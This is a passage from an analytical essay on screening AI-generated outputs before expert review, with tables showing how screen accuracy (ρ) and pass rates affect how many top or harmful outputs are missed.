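Arbuzov and colleagues propose making review capacity grow with the number of submissions. One author of each submission would read for the conference, and 20 of these readers would rank a short summary of each paper that passes an AI check. Only the best 30% of submissions would get full reviews. In the simulation, this design takes 3.4 expert hours per paper instead of 6 and accepts 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, up from 74%, because averaging 20 independent rankings removes most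 of the error. If readers share part of their error, the acceptance rate for these papers falls to 81.5%. Nobody has measured how accurately people judge these summaries, and readers may favour work that is easy to summarise.

### What the experts would have missed anyway

A screen does no harm by dropping a good output that the experts would have rejected. Suppose the experts recognise 60% of the top outputs they read, which is about what a single full review achieves when a conference accepts a tenth of its papers. If half of all outputs pass and the screen's errors are independent of the experts', the top 100 outputs divide like this:

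| | Experts would recognise it | Experts would miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen passes it | 49 | 32 | 81 |
| Screen drops it | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Without the screen, the experts would have found 60 of the 100. With it they find 49, so the screen lowers the detection rate by 11 percentage points, not 19. The experts' own errors lower it by much more.

In general, the loss from screening is the share of top outputs that the screen drops, multiplied by the share of those that the experts would have recognised. Correlated errors reduce the second number. For example, if the screen and the experts both underrate clumsy writing, the experts might have recognised only 30% of the dropped outputs, and the loss would be about 6 points. If they would have recognised none, the screen would cause no loss.

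Correlated errors reduce the loss much less when the screen is tight. If the screen passes a twentieth of all outputs, it drops 80 of the top 100. With independent errors, the experts would have recognised 48 of those 80, which leaves them with 12 of the 60 they would have recognised without the screen. Even if errors were so correlated that the screen dropped all 40 outputs the experts would have missed, it would still drop 40 that they would have recognised.

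The comparison so far assumes that experts could have read everything with the same care. In practice, a screen lets them spend longer on the outputs that remain, which can more than offset the screen's losses. Suppose a team has 10,000 outputs, enough expert time for 10,000 reviews, and room to accept 500 outputs. The screen has a ρ of 0.32, each review is as accurate as a conference review, and all errors are independent.

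| How the team uses its reviews | Top 100 outputs that it accepts |
|---|---|
| One review for every output | 40 |
| One review for every output, combined with the screen's score | 46 |
| The screen drops half, and the rest get two reviews each | 55 |
| A lottery drops half, and the rest get two reviews each | 37 |

The screen wrongly discards 19 of the top 100, but the team still accepts 15 more than it would with no screen. The team also does better than one that treats the same score as an extra opinion. The lottery shows that the second review isn't worth having if the team makes room for it by discarding outputs at random.

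Bergstrom and Gross find a similar benefit in a model of a single journal where reviews become less accurate as reviewers take on more papers. Desk rejection raises the quality of published papers, reduces reviewers' workload and saves authors wasted submissions. Without it, overloaded reviewers make more mistakes, which leads more people to submit weak papers and overloads reviewers further. However, the editors in their examples are better judges than the economics editors, with first impressions equivalent to a ρ of 0.45 or 0.71. The benefit shrinks as those impressions become less accurate.

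### Screening against harm

The same table applies when a team wants to catch the worst outputs. The score then measures suspicion, the top 1% becomes the most harmful 1%, and the misses are harmful outputs that the screen wrongly clears. With a ρ of 0.32 and enough expert time to check 5% of outputs, 80% of the most harmful 1% go into use without expert review. If experts recognise 60% of the harmful outputs they see, the team stops 12 in every 100 of the most harmful outputs.

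These percentages may be much harder to accept when screening for harm than when searching for good work. A discovery that a journal rejects can appear elsewhere, while a harmful output may do irreversible damage. A search may also need to pass only one of several good outputs, whereas a screen for harm has to catch every dangerous one. If a batch contains ten outputs that would each lead to the same important discovery, and the screen's errors are independent, a screen that drops 80% of such outputs still has about an 89% chance of passing at least one. If the batch instead contains ten outputs that could each cause a disaster, a screen that misses only 19% of them has about an 88% chance of clearing at least one.

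A screen would need a ρ of about 0.95 to clear no more than 1% of the most harmful outputs while sending experts 5% of all outputs. Few teams could expect to reach that, so a team facing severe harm would do better to hold back outputs that experts haven't read, or to use a check that doesn't rely on opinion. The team should also expect a lower ρ if anyone is trying to get harmful outputs past the screen.

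### How much the assumptions matter

Most of the doubt concerns the value of ρ. The next table shows how the losses change under different assumptions.

| Assumption | ρ | Top 1% dropped if half pass | If a tenth pass | If a twentieth pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.32 | 19% | 67% | 80% |
| The screen also uses the field and the author's record | 0.56 | 4% | 40% | 57% |
| Half the unexplained variation in citations is luck | 0.45 | 9% | 54% | 69% |
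| Highest value that fits the three medical journals | 0.22 | 27% | 76% | 86% |
| Producers learn to imitate good work, and ρ halves | 0.16 | 33% | 81% | 89% |
| Losses for novel outputs, if the screen underrates them by half a standard deviation | 0.32 | 36% | 84% | 91% |

The correlation of 0.32 from Card and DellaVigna leaves out what a paper's field and its authors' records already predict. Adding that information would raise ρ to about 0.56. That may be realistic for a journal, but field and author records help little with 10,000 outputs from one AI model on one subject, which all have the same author and field. Luck in citations also lowers the estimate. If luck accounts for half of the variation that field and record leave unexplained, the correlation with the other half is 0.32/√0.5, or about 0.45.

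The record of the three medical journals suggests a ρ below 0.32. If ρ were 0.32, seven or eight of the 14 most-cited papers should have reached reviewers at the journals' pass rate of about 23%, but only two did. The chance of two or fewer would be about 0.3%. The highest ρ compatible with the 95% confidence interval for those 14 papers is about 0.22, though these editors were not selecting for citations. The survey of ecologists implies a higher ρ, about 0.5 at a journal that desk-rejects 40% of its papers, though the survey's sample was more favourable to editors.

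AI screens may do better than an editor's quick look. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tested AI reviewers on pairs of machine-learning papers, one of higher quality than the other. The reviewers ranked 66–83% of pairs correctly, and stronger models did better. If each pair had one paper from the bottom half of the pool and one from the top half, these results correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.35 to 0.7. If the two groups were further apart in quality, the pairs were easier to rank and ρ is lower. Even with a ρ of 0.7, a screen that passes one output in twenty would lose 39% of the top outputs.

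The value of outputs may have heavier tails than a bell curve, with a few outputs worth far more than the curve would predict. The table's estimates still hold as long as the screen's score keeps rising with an output's rank, because whether an output is in the top 1% depends only on its rank. Card and DellaVigna also allow for very unequal quality by assuming that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

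Suppose each standard deviation of w multiplies an output's worth by 7.4, so that the top 1% of outputs hold 37% of the total worth. If ρ is 0.32 and 5% of outputs pass, the screen drops 80% of the outputs in the top 1% but 76% of that group's worth, because more valuable outputs tend to score higher. It still drops about 65% of the outputs in the top 0.01%.

The screen misses more of the top outputs if scores stop rising with worth near the top, which could happen if the best work looks strange. The table's last row assumes a score penalty of half a standard deviation for a small group of novel outputs. The penalty nearly doubles the losses when half of all outputs pass. It matters less at tighter pass rates, because the screen already drops most of the top outputs without it.

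**Adaptation.** *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect a lower ρ. In its model, an editor can't see how good researchers are and relies partly on how ambitious their papers look. This works while ambitious papers are hard enough to produce that weaker researchers don't imitate them. As AI makes them easier to produce, the editor has to demand ever more ambitious papers to tell researchers apart, and those papers take longer to check. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. Reviewers then volunteer less time because they expect to accomplish less with it. None of this happens in the model if the editor can observe quality directly, so the outcome depends on whether screens remain informative.

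Achim cites evidence that one familiar signal has already reversed. More sophisticated writing went with a higher chance of publication among human-written manuscripts, but a lower chance among those written with the help of language models. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* also cites an estimate, from 18,787 submissions, that the link between acceptance and later citations has weakened. Neither result measures ρ for a screen, but both suggest that it may be falling.

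In *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation*, Fourie considers what happens when authors can run the screening tool themselves. If some of them game it, passing the screen shows mainly that an author had the resources to game it.

High agreement between reviewers would not reveal this problem. When Arbuzov and colleagues let polished presentation sway every reviewer, their simulated committees agreed with each other on 56% of accepted papers, up from 50%. But they accepted 66% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, down from 75%.

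Authors usually hold back their weakest work, so journals receive a narrower range of quality than an AI system's unfiltered output. A wider range is easier to sort. If AI outputs vary twice as much in quality as the economics papers did, and the screen's errors stay the same size, ρ rises from 0.32 to about 0.56. But AI also polishes worthless papers, which would make the errors larger. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and the answer probably differs between proofs, programs and essays.

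A team can estimate ρ from its own audit sample instead of assuming a value. In the earlier audit of 300 discards, recall was about 63% at a pass rate of 10%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.66, with a range of about 0.46 to 0.82.
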